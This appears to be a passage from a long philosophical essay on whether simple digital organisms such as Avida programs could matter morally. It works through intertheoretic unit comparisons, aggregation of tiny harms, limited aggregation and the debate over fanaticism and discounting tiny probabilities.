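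One proposal is to rescale every view so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. In the elephant case, the two options then tie. Tomasik doesn't trust the rule in general. One reason is that it would favour selfishness in someone unsure whether to care only about themselves, since it is far easier to bring one person close to their best possible life than to do the same for every animal on Earth. He prefers to imagine a parliament in which each view has a faction and the factions bargain over how to divide his time and money.

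This distinction is hard to apply to digital organisms. Whether a simulated animal has a damage signal that overrides its other behaviour is a factual question. But Tomasik thinks we are partly deciding what to care about when we judge whether such a signal in a 20-unit network amounts to a hundredth of a fly's pain or a ten-billionth. He allows expected-value calculations when the uncertainty is about the facts that bear on sentience, but he also thinks sentience is a loose category. By his own reasoning, then, his warning applies to most of the spread in w and perhaps some of the spread in p.

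Holden Karnofsky met the same difficulty in deciding how to divide charitable money between humans and animals. Writing in 2018 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he considered a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count for 1% of a human's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. If the human is the unit, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number, and even a small credence in the second possibility makes helping the people better. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive, because it seemed right that more is at stake in the world if animals matter, but he didn't find a clear principle for choosing it.

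His practical answer was to stop looking for a single unit. Open Philanthropy planned to divide its money between worldviews and spend each share by that worldview's standards. It also considered making an exception by accepting an ordinary loss by one worldview's standards when an opportunity was unusually good by another's.

Karnofsky's chicken example has a further consequence for digital organisms, because most people think it very likely that an Avida program feels nothing and so has zero weight. In that case, an insect that does feel is worth infinitely many such programs, which makes the insect's average worth in programs infinite however much credence the other possibilities get. Anyone who thinks digital organisms might have no weight therefore has a good reason not to use them as the unit, but this doesn't tell us whether to use insects or humans.

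### Measuring everything against human experience

Michael St. Jules and Shiller both argue for using humans as the unit of comparison, because people know directly how bad their own pain is and learning more about the brain doesn't change that. In Shiller's example, a pricked finger hurts the same however the number of neurons relates to suffering. If the value of human experience is the fixed unit, the uncertainty is about how closely other creatures resemble us, which is a question of fact. Rethink Priorities used this method to estimate welfare ranges, giving humans a weight of 1 and non-existence 0 under every theory.

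Using a human as the unit does give a single answer for the organisms that count for either 1/100 or 1/10¹⁰ of an insect. But that answer depends on how much an insect counts for, compared with a human, in each of the two cases, which the example didn't specify.

| Weight of an insect if an organism is 1/100 of one | Weight of an insect if an organism is 1/10¹⁰ of one | One insect is worth |
|---|---|---|
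| 1/10 of a human | 1 in 1 million of a human | 100 organisms |
| The same in both cases | The same in both cases | 200 organisms |
| 1 in 100 million of a human | 1/10 of a human | 900 million organisms |

In the first row, an insect averages about 0.05 of a human's moral weight and a digital organism about 0.0005. In the last row, an insect still averages about 0.05, but an organism averages less than a ten-billionth. Rules that base moral weight on size follow the pattern of the first row, because a lower exponent raises the insect's weight and also narrows the gap between the insect and anything smaller. Someone unsure only about the exponent will therefore get a result fairly favourable to digital organisms.

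Critics of the human unit object that it seems arbitrary. An alien who reasoned in the same way would fix the value of alien experience instead, and the human and the alien could each conclude that the other's suffering deserves priority. Shiller replies that they would be reasoning from different evidence, since each knows only its own kind of experience from the inside. That may be right, but it makes the estimated weight of an insect depend on who is estimating it, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the weight depends only on the insect.

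People also don't have one fixed unit even for themselves. Someone may be unsure whether an hour of toothache is worse than a lasting disappointment, and by how much, and the two-envelopes problem then reappears between the two. St. Jules accepts this and suggests calculating separately for each reference point, then using some other method, such as Tomasik's parliament, to settle any disagreement between the results.

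Using a human as the unit of comparison assumes that there is a fact about how much a creature's experience resembles ours. That is easier to believe about a chicken than about the 80-instruction programs this argument concerns, and Shiller warns against extending the method straightforwardly to non-biological systems. In *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, Fischer and Sebo consider comparisons between humans and machines difficult but potentially tractable.

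Even so, the dispute has little effect on the conclusion about present runs. An average can't exceed its largest input, so no choice of unit can raise the organism's weight above 1/100 of an insect, the figure already used in the high column. The dispute matters much more when the totals on the two sides are close.

### Faster hardware and more complex organisms

Hardware can raise N by holding more organisms at once or by running them faster. The latest chip in this line of research has 883,350 processors and 44 gigabytes of memory, according to Moreno and colleagues. In *Trackable Island-model Genetic Algorithms at Wafer Scale* (2024), each organism took up 16 bytes. At that size, the newer chip could hold about 2.75 billion organisms if it stored nothing else. Matching the number of insects would take more than 3 billion such chips.

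The effect of chip speed is harder to assess. A chip that runs twice as fast produces twice as many births, but the lives are half as long and no more organisms exist at once. Total suffering doubles if it depends on the number of operations, as Tomasik's laptop comparison implies, but stays the same if it depends on clock time.

Sebo imagines populations of microbes or AI systems that outnumber insects by the same ratio as insects outnumber humans. With 8 billion humans and 10¹⁹ insects, such a population would have about 10²⁸ individuals. The largest run of digital organisms so far had about 2 × 10⁸ alive at once.

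More complex organisms could change the estimate much faster. If a machine can run a million 20-unit controllers at once, and computation is proportional to the number of units, it could instead run 10,000 networks of 2,000 units. On the linear rule, each network counts for 100 times as much as a controller, so the total weight stays the same and E rises in proportion to p. On the square-root rule, each network counts for only ten times as much, so E rises only if p rises more than tenfold. On the flat rule, p has to rise more than a hundredfold.

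Increases of that size are possible because p starts so low. The illustrative credence for a small controller was about six in 10,000. Someone who gave a one in ten chance of sentience to a larger network, with memory, internal feedback and signals for hunger and injury, would raise p about 170-fold. Expected suffering would then increase on all three rules, even though the machine could run only a hundredth as many creatures. If the computing needed depended on connections instead of units, the same machine could run only about 100 of the larger networks. Expected suffering would then rise only on the linear rule for units, where p must grow more than a hundredfold, as it does in this example.

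## Whether many tiny harms add up to a large one

Every total above relies on premise 4, that harms add up across individuals. To test this premise separately, suppose that digital organisms certainly feel something, and that each one suffers a billionth as much as a person in agony. If harms add up, a trillion of them suffer as much as 1,000 people in agony. Someone who could spare either the organisms or 999 people should then spare the organisms. Many people would spare the 999 people instead, however many organisms there were, but it is hard to find a principle that supports this choice and has no worse implications in other cases.

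### The repugnant and rebugnant conclusions

The best-known objection to this kind of addition involves happiness. On the total view, a population is better the more total welfare it contains. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, the total view implies that some much larger population would be better, even if its members have lives "barely worth living" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*). Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

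Sebo uses small steps to reach the conclusion that a vast population with one unit of pleasure each is better than a smaller, much happier one. Population A has one million people with one million units each, and population B has two million people with 999,999 units each. B seems better, since it has twice as many people and they are almost as happy. By the same reasoning, four million people with 999,998 units each are better still, and so on. After 999,999 steps everyone has one unit, and the number of people has about 301,000 digits. That is far more people than needed to exceed A's total pleasure. A contains a trillion units, so any population of more than a trillion people with one unit each contains more.

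Sebo's rebugnant conclusion substitutes ants for the people who have one unit each. If the ants would enjoy more pleasure in total than the humans, someone choosing which population to create should choose the ants, other things being equal. Sebo accepts this in theory. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that people who favour their own species and grasp large numbers poorly would find this one implausible even if it were true.

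In practice, Sebo thinks humans probably won't have to give priority to creating insects in the near future. We know much better how to give humans good lives than how to do so for ants, most of whose offspring die young. Human survival may also be necessary for many other beings to flourish later. These reasons could weaken as knowledge improves, and they apply less to arguments for reducing suffering, because researchers can do that by running fewer programs.

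Schwitzgebel's *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025) uses the example of the yayfly, an insect from a Ned Beauman novel that is bred to spend its few hours of adult life in bliss. Suppose each one gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime, and 100 million a day take the same resources to sustain as one person. Over a human life of 100,000 days, the flies would enjoy 10 million human lifetimes' worth of pleasure. Even at a 0.1% chance that they are sentient, the expected figure is 10,000 lifetimes, though Schwitzgebel writes "a thousand". He offers the result as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism. Sebo thinks other theories face versions of the problem too, if they include a duty to help others or not to harm them.

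Digital organisms raise the reverse of the repugnant conclusion, in which a vast number of slightly bad lives is worse than a large population in great suffering. Rejecting the repugnant conclusion does not automatically rule out the reverse.

### Small steps and where they lead

A similar sequence seems to show that tiny pains add up. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes an argument that thousands of pricks with a 3 mm pin are worse than one prick with a 4 mm pin, thousands with a 2 mm pin are worse than one with a 3 mm pin, and so on. If so, some enormous number of pinpricks would be worse than one stab with a sword. Tomasik isn't sure that suffering is continuous in this way.

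Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, found a gap in arguments of this type. The pains could get weaker at every step and still never become as weak as a pinprick. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of n equal pains of intensity x is

x × n ÷ (n + 1)

One pain of intensity 10 then has a badness of 5. Six pains of intensity 6 are worse, as are 51 pains of intensity 5.1. But no number of pains of intensity 5 is as bad, because their combined badness approaches 5 without reaching it. Under this rule, enough slightly weaker pains can always outweigh stronger ones, but no number of pinpricks can outweigh agony.

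Sebo's sequence reaches the bottom because each step removes exactly one unit. But this assumes that a larger population can make up for the loss of a whole unit at every level, which is a stronger claim than that it can make up for some small loss. Broome argues that we can't reliably tell these claims apart by intuition, and that the stronger one is equivalent to the repugnant conclusion, so it can't independently support that conclusion. This doesn't refute the total view, which implies the repugnant conclusion directly, but it does mean that the case for adding up tiny harms can't rest on the pins example.

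### Caps, averages and critical levels

Awkwardly, the illustrative rule implies that a headache matters less if many other people have headaches. Other non-additive views also make the badness of a harm depend on who else exists. On the average view, the best population is the one with the highest average welfare. According to *Population Ethics*, variable-value views approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

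Views that rank worlds by average welfare make large numbers of organisms seem harmless only when everyone else is left out, as Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. If a world contained only a trillion organisms with a welfare of −0.001 each, its average would be −0.001. A world containing only one person with a welfare of −100 would have an average of −100, which is far worse. But if each world also contained 10¹⁷ past animals with an average welfare of zero, the organisms would lower the average by about 10⁻⁸ and the person would lower it by 10⁻¹⁵. The organisms would then do ten million times as much harm, the same ratio that simple addition gives.

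Tarsney and Thomas give 10¹⁷ as a cautious lower bound on the number of past beings on Earth with any welfare. About 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals alone have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. A defender of the average view could leave out the past and count only beings whom our choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who do this at different times can frustrate each other's aims, even if they share the same theory and information.

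The average view also strangely implies that creating a digital organism with a bad life counts as an improvement if the average life is worse. This condition may hold, since Tarsney and Thomas find it plausible that the average welfare of past animals was slightly below zero.

Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. Parfit (2016) notes that they avoid the original repugnant conclusion but imply a weaker form, in which the vast population's lives are just above that level. The standard version of these views makes digital organisms a bigger problem, because if the critical level is 1 unit and a program's lifetime welfare is close to zero, each program counts as a loss of almost a full unit, even if it never suffers.

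### Limited aggregation

Some people deny that suffering adds up across individuals. C. S. Lewis argued that nobody feels the total, so a million other sufferers add no pain to the worst that one person can feel. Tomasik replies that the same argument applies within a single life, since nobody feels a lifetime's total suffering at any one moment either. Someone who refused to add up suffering across moments might prefer a century of agony at intensity 99 to one minute at intensity 100.

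A more popular position is limited aggregation, on which smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one only if each is comparable to it in severity. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) describes two common judgements that this position explains. One is that we ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. The other is that we ought to save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Mann (2026), who defends a view of this kind, gives mild headaches as an example of harms too weak to count against a premature death.

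*On Limited Aggregation* sets out Voorhoeve's rule, which gives a claim to everyone whose welfare is at stake. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest sum of claims that count.

Under this rule, a program's faint pain would not count against a human death. But a decision about an Avida run rarely involves a human death. If sparing the programs took only a few minutes of a researcher's time, the researcher's claim would be much weaker, and it is less clear that the programs' claims would be irrelevant. Limited aggregation therefore protects people's most important interests better than it protects research practices.

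Under limited aggregation, whether a claim counts depends on which other claims are present, so adding claims can reverse a result. Suppose a claim must be at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A hundred claims of strength 5 then beat ten of strength 30, by 500 to 300. If the first side gains two claims of strength 101 and the second gains one of strength 100, the claims of strength 5 no longer count. The second side then wins by 400 to 202, even though it gained less. Joe Horton calls such results one horn of a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* disputes that they are fatal.

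### Lohmar on species with low welfare

Limited aggregation, the view that tiny benefits never add up to outweigh a much larger one, seems to put saving a human life ahead of helping any number of digital organisms. Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, tests this reasoning for species whose welfare ranges are several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. The largest benefit anyone could give a member of such a species is tiny next to saving a human life, so on this view no number of these benefits can outweigh the life.

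Lohmar objects by imagining a species with a welfare range so much larger than ours that saving one member does a million times as much good as the largest benefit a human can receive. Suppose the same resources could instead give a billion humans that largest benefit. Helping the humans would do 1,000 times as much good in total, but the principle still favours the single member of the other species, which Lohmar thinks is clearly wrong. One could reply that major human benefits pass some absolute threshold of importance, while those of simpler creatures don't. But the beings with the larger welfare range would presumably set the threshold above our benefits, and we have no good reason to trust our own choice.

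He also argues from fairness. Money can almost always help save a human life, so giving human lives absolute priority would mean never spending money on simpler creatures. Even spending a minute to free a trapped bee would be wrong, because saved minutes add up. He argues from empathy that a creature's greatest joy may be small by our standards but is still the best thing that can happen to that creature.

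Lohmar proposes counting a benefit if it is large enough either absolutely or relative to what the recipient can experience. On this view, no number of headaches can outweigh a human life, but enough headaches can outweigh a bee's life, and enough bees' lives can outweigh a human life. He calls the conclusion "very preliminary". If it is right, sparing enough digital organisms the worst they can feel could also outweigh a human life, though no number of trivial benefits could.

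The argument from empathy is hard to apply to a network of 20 units, which may have no point of view to imagine. The argument from a larger species is better because it only requires us to consider how we would want beings greater than ourselves to treat us.

### Tomasik's two thresholds

Tomasik expresses a similar choice as two formulas. Let S be an organism's suffering relative to its own typical levels, w its moral weight, and T a threshold below which suffering doesn't count. One formula adds up w × S for every organism whose S is above T, and the other does so only for organisms whose w × S is above T.

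Suppose agony has an S of 90, a pinprick has an S of 2, T is 10, and an organism has a billionth of a human's moral weight.

| Case | No threshold | Threshold applied to S | Threshold applied to w × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion organisms in agony | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0 |
| A trillion people with a pinprick | 2 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| One person in agony | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Both thresholds exclude the pinpricks. If the threshold applies to S, the organisms matter as much as 1,000 people in agony. If it applies to w × S, they don't matter at all, however many there are, because each one's weighted suffering is 0.00000009, which is below the threshold.

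Tomasik prefers to apply the threshold to S. He argues that a video-game character being shot would give up almost anything to avoid it, if it could make such trades, and that its suffering has little weight only because its mind is so simple. He also imagines a future mind with far greater emotional depth than ours. If the threshold applied to w × S, human torture could count as a pinprick next to that mind's suffering, so that no number of tortured people could outweigh five seconds of its agony.

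The choice depends on what a low moral weight means. If suffering is a real quantity and simple creatures have less of it, their agony is like a pinprick, and it makes sense to apply the threshold to w × S. If their pain is less rich but no less intense, or if w expresses how much the evaluator cares, applying it to S makes more sense. But Tomasik's preferred rule doesn't automatically include every digital organism. An Avida program repeats much the same routine throughout its life, so it is unclear what would make any moment worse than usual.

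### Refusing to compare

Another way to reject the total is to deny that human and animal welfare are comparable. Sebo notes that people who reject hedonism may be able to do this, and cites the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. If a program's pain and a person's pain have no common scale, then w is undefined and nobody can calculate E in human units.

Treating human and program suffering as incomparable doesn't give humans priority. It means nobody can say that a person's agony matters more than a program's slightest discomfort, although almost everyone believes it does. Suffering could still be compared between programs, so a run that caused them less of it would be better than one that caused more, other things being equal.

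A lexical view allows tiny and large harms to be compared but denies that enough tiny harms can add up to a large one. Baker describes a version on which some quantity of hellish lives is worse than any quantity of barely bad ones. That would prevent faintly unhappy programs from outweighing people in terrible suffering. But a view that treated human goods as lexically superior because they are human would face Lohmar's objection again, since a greater species might have goods superior to ours.

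### Accepting the conclusion or giving up the principles

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong develop their conditional claim about humanity's priority in a review of three books by Jonathan Birch, Sebo and the anthropologist Webb Keane. One of their examples combines the ethical premise that the concern we owe a being is proportional to its capacity for good and bad experiences with the scientific premise that insects have at least a millionth of a human's capacity. If there are 10¹⁹ insects, these premises imply that we owe them as much total concern as at least 10 trillion humans, more than 1,000 times the number alive.

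Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that Birch and Sebo stop short of where their principles lead. Birch would let panels of citizens decide which precautions are proportionate, but they calculate that if each species had panel seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience, insects would have about 100 seats for every human one, even with only a 10% chance of being sentient. Sebo's book takes seriously the possibility that insects matter morally, that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, that their welfare adds up, and that equal interests count equally across species. Together these claims seem to require diverting a runaway trolley away from two ants and towards a human stranger.

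According to the paper, several claims can each be a live possibility without their combination being one. If each of Sebo's four claims independently had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 6%. One coauthor is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to replace or qualify any principle that implies this.

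Present digital organisms are too few to force a decision about whether tiny harms add up. Even if each of the 226 million organisms in the largest run certainly had a millionth of a human's capacity to suffer, together they would count for as much as about 226 people for ten minutes. Matching the 8 billion people alive now would take about 35 million such runs at once.

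## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Premise 5 is that uncertain outcomes count in proportion to their probability. Most people reason roughly this way about even odds. The premise is much harder to accept when the probability is one in a billion and the possible harm is large enough to make up for it. The argument about digital organisms often uses numbers like these. Philosophers disagree about such cases, partly because every position on them has a consequence that seems absurd.

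### Pascal's mugging and Pascal's bugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The number has too many digits to write out with all the atoms in the known universe. On the most common formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is, and a special notation can express this number in a few symbols. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so anyone who maximises expected value should pay, even if they don't believe the stranger. Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, but called this a hack and left the problem open.

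Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Blaise Pascal a deal instead. Pascal hands over a wallet worth one happy day to him, and the mugger will use magic to give him many more happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain is

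10¹⁸ × 1/10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and Pascal, who values happy days in proportion to their number, gives up the wallet.

Pascal had a better answer earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offered ordinary money. He replied that a thief was much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100. If the probability falls as fast as the promise grows, larger promises are worth no more in expectation than small ones. This defence fails when the mugger claims magic powers, because someone with unlimited powers could deliver any amount.

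Pascal's bugging, Sebo's version, applies the same arithmetic to microbes, which certainly exist but are very unlikely to be sentient, whereas the mugger's victims would be sentient but almost certainly don't exist. Digital organisms are like the microbes. This makes the argument about them harder to dismiss in one way, because Pascal's better answer, that a larger promise is less likely to be true, no longer works. Adding programs to a run doesn't make any of them less likely to feel. The argument is easier to dismiss in another way, because nobody can enlarge the population just by naming a bigger number. A mugger can always name a number large enough to offset whatever probability his victim chooses, but the largest run so far had 226 million organisms alive at once, and a larger one would need more memory. Forecasts of vast future populations are closer to the mugging, because their numbers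 are also guesses.

Another reply to the mugger is that he might be just as likely to kill the people if he gets the money, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply is weak, because a threat is at least slight evidence about what he will do. It is stronger when applied to programs, which make no threats or promises and might enjoy their lives.

### The case for fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed value, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, a gamble with that probability of yielding some large enough finite value is better than the guarantee. Its opening example is a choice between spending $2,000 on malaria nets, which would certainly save one life, and spending it on speculative research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of making infinitely many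 blissful lives possible in the far future. Someone who values lives in proportion to their number and maximises expected value should fund the research, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

Wilkinson also defends fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. Saving 10 billion lives with probability 0.999999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Saving a number of lives written with 10 billion zeros, with probability 0.999999², seems better still. Each step gives up a millionth of the remaining probability to save vastly more lives. After about 14 million steps the probability is below one in a million, and after about 35 million it is below one in 10¹⁵. If every gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. The argument assumes only that a large enough gain can always compensate for some slight loss of probability, and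 that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that there are only three ways to respond to a chain of trades that each slightly lower the probability of a much larger payoff. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years at a probability of 0.999, then 100 years at 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years at a probability below one in 10²¹, so its owner will almost certainly die that night. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the whole series is worth accepting. On a timid theory, some trade should be rejected, because at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability.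 Anyone who rejects both kinds of theory has to give up transitivity.

For digital organisms, the same chain applies with suffering in place of happy life. A 0.999 chance of ten years of suffering seems worse than one year for certain, a 0.999² chance of 100 years seems worse still, and so on. By the end, a person should accept a year of suffering to avoid a chance below one in 10²¹ of an astronomically longer period. A timid person avoids this conclusion, but at some step must prefer a risk of unlimited extra suffering to a tiny increase in the probability of a much smaller amount. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about suffering especially implausible, since another year of a bad life doesn't seem any less bad when many others came before it.

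Most people's main objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These results are good reason to distrust the feeling that a 1% chance is negligible. They are weaker evidence about a chance of one in 10¹⁵, where treating the probability as zero might also be an error but would rarely do any harm.

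### Russell's reply

Another argument against timidity is that it makes choices depend on places we can't affect. On a timid view, the best way to create happy lives here can depend on how many people might live in a distant galaxy. This violates separability, the principle that adding the same far-off events to two options never changes which is better.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, which is at least as hard to give up. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one.

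Suppose a lottery W flips a coin until it lands heads, and creates two happy lives if that takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as W, but every prize is one life smaller, so W is better than either. By Separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

Now suppose one extra coin links X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Each lottery keeps its original odds, but together X and Y always create exactly twice as many lives as W. Separability and stochastic dominance therefore imply that two copies of W are better than X and Y together, even though the two pairs always have identical results.

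Russell considers limiting Separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The limited principle avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but it is unclear why distant events should be irrelevant only to such gambles. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true and finds every consistent position strange.

Beckstead and Thomas make a related objection to recklessness. A reckless person can choose a series of prizes so that they prefer a one in two chance of the first to a modest sure thing, a one in four chance of the second to the first for certain, and so on. They would then prefer a gamble that offers all these prizes at those odds to any prize it can yield, so whatever they won, they would want to trade it for another try.

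### Ignoring small probabilities

Probability discounting blocks fanaticism by ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a 1714 letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli, and cite Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton as recent defenders.

Smith argues that nobody can assign exact probabilities, so any usable rule must tolerate small errors, including the rule that lets people ignore outcomes of probability zero. Wilkinson replies that repeating this reasoning would let people ignore outcomes of any probability. If the rule "ignore anything below one in a billion" must also tolerate small errors, then people may ignore anything below two in a billion, then three, and so on.

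Monton argues that maximising expected value works well on average over many repetitions, but that nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-billion gamble. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force when people choose for themselves, but points out that in ethics many people make many choices, and together they can expect to get close to the average. This reply is weaker for digital organisms, because the gambles have to be independent for their results to average out. Whether an Avida program feels anything is a single fact, so all the laboratories that run Avida win or lose the same bet together. Averaging would have to come from other, unrelated gambles.

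The simplest form of discounting, which ignores any outcome less probable than some threshold, has a technical flaw. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into billions of slightly different ways those years might go, each less probable than the threshold. Ignoring them all would make the chance count for nothing. Tail discounting avoids this by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at either end, where the combined probability is below the threshold.

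Tail discounting still has an awkward boundary, since it treats a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives as no better than a chance just above it of creating one. It can also lead to terrible results when many people each ignore a small chance. Suppose an asteroid will end all life unless deflected, and a billion people can each fire a missile with an independent one in a billion chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, they have about a 63% chance of success, but if each ignores probabilities below one in 100 million, nobody fires.

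### An epistemic reason to round down

In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Hayley Clatterbuck tries to explain why some small probabilities deserve to be ignored and others don't. Her explanation depends on the difference between a known chance and a credence about what the world is like. A fair American roulette wheel has a known 18 in 38 chance of landing on red, or about 47%. Someone who thinks a strange casino's wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always land on black should have a credence in red of about 24%, which partly reflects ignorance about the wheel.

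The asteroid missiles have known chances, which may be worth acting on however small they are. But no evidence could establish whether the probability of the mugger's promise is one in a trillion or one in a quadrillion. According to Clatterbuck, we may sometimes round such credences down to zero because our evidence is too coarse to guide a choice between them. The threshold is then not arbitrary, because it is the point at which we can no longer use the evidence to distinguish one probability from another. In an online comment, Clatterbuck adds that someone could accept Wilkinson's trades when the chances are known precisely but decline them when they aren't.

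The probability that an Avida program feels anything is a credence about which theory of consciousness is right, so this defence applies to it. But a probability that evidence can't narrow down isn't necessarily small. The range suggested earlier for a self-copying program was one in a trillion to one in a thousand, and rounding to zero picks a value below all of it. The defence works better when the whole range is tiny, as it is for the mugger and perhaps for a number stored on a wafer-scale chip.

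In the comments, Clatterbuck gives a range of 0.75 to 1 for the probability that chickens are sentient and 0.05 to 0.75 for shrimp. Clatterbuck thinks we should care a lot about narrowing the ranges for invertebrates and AI systems if research can do so.

### Bounded value

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to count every probability but limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Expected value theory implies fanaticism if and only if value has no upper limit. If there were also a limit on how bad an outcome could be, adding more suffering programs would eventually make the world hardly any worse.

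If value has a lower limit and the suffering of 10¹⁹ insects has already brought the world close to it, torturing one more person would hardly make the world worse either. Clatterbuck prefers rounding down tiny probabilities, partly because bounded value conflicts with theories of what is valuable, such as the total view, that have no such limit.

Theories on which value is bounded can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, which is almost certain. Another would benefit a few people, but only if the conspiracy theory were true. If the past was good, the world is already close to the upper limit of value, so even a benefit to everyone adds almost nothing. A bounded theory can therefore favour the second policy,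 which will almost certainly help nobody.

### Background uncertainty

Christian Tarsney takes a more permissive approach that relies on stochastic dominance and doesn't require any particular attitude to risk. On its own, stochastic dominance can't rank a small sure benefit against a tiny chance of a large one, because the sure benefit is more likely to provide at least a little and the gamble is more likely to provide a lot. But nobody knows how good or bad the rest of the world is, and adding this uncertainty to both options can make one stochastically dominate the other.

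Let B be the unknown value of everything else, in whole units, and compare one extra unit for certain with a probability p of V extra units. If the gamble is independent of B, it is at least as good by stochastic dominance when, for every number x,

p × P(x − V < B ≤ x) ≥ P(B = x)

In other words, the probability that B falls somewhere in the V values up to x must be at least 1/p times the probability that it equals x exactly. Suppose B has a single most likely value, V is enormous and p is one in a thousand. The condition then holds if, below the most likely value, the probability falls by slightly less than 0.1% for each unit that B decreases. If p is one in 10¹⁵, the probability must fall by less than about one part in 10¹⁵ per unit, so the more uncertain we are about the world, the smaller the probabilities we must take into account.

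The same reasoning applies to accepting a small loss to avoid a tiny chance of great suffering. We are so uncertain about the welfare of 10¹⁹ insects that we might have to take seriously even a very small chance that programs suffer. But the calculation assumes that the gamble is independent of that background uncertainty, which is doubtful here because theories that imply Avida programs feel something tend to imply that insects do too.

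Wilkinson finds this dependence on background uncertainty absurd. He describes a case in which someone who rejects fanaticism judges a risky option better than a safe one because they don't know what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, even though they would judge it no better whatever they learned. Wilkinson would avoid this by accepting fanaticism and preferring a sufficiently good gamble from the start. Russell replies that fanaticism also conflicts with the principle behind the objection, which is that if one option isn't better than another whatever the answer to a question, it isn't better before we know the answer. Under fanaticism, a gamble can be better than every one of its possible outcomes, and such gambles violate the principle if stochastic dominance is true.

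### Organisms, designs and actions

Anyone who discounts probabilities below a threshold has to decide which probability to compare with it. For digital organisms, it could be the probability that one organism is sentient, that any organism of a certain design is, or that a decision affects any sentient organism.

Suppose a run contains a billion programs, a million of each of 1,000 designs. Each program has a one in 10 million chance of being sentient, and the threshold is one in a million. The expected number of sentient programs is 100 in every row of the table, but the probability that at least one program is sentient varies widely between rows.

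| What settles whether a program is sentient | One organism | Any organism of one design | Any organism in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact for all programs | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| A separate fact for each design | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| A separate fact for each program | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10 | Almost certain |

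Discounting by organism gives the run no weight in any row, even the last, where the run almost certainly contains sentient programs. This repeats the asteroid mistake and is a good reason not to discount this way. The first row best describes programs of similar design, because their probabilities of sentience are strongly correlated. All three ways of discounting give the same answer in that row.

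The second row shows that the result also depends on what counts as a single action. A researcher who decides on all 1,000 designs at once has to consider a chance of one in 10,000, while one who decides on them one at a time faces 1,000 separate chances of one in 10 million and can ignore them all. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to a whole policy, since otherwise people could avoid considering the risk by dividing up their decisions.

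Tail discounting applies to whole outcomes. If Avida programs can suffer, much other software and many simple animals probably can too, so outcomes in which the programs can suffer would be among the worst. If those outcomes fall in the ignored tail, the calculation leaves out the animals' suffering in them as well as the programs'.

### When is concern for digital organisms fanatical?

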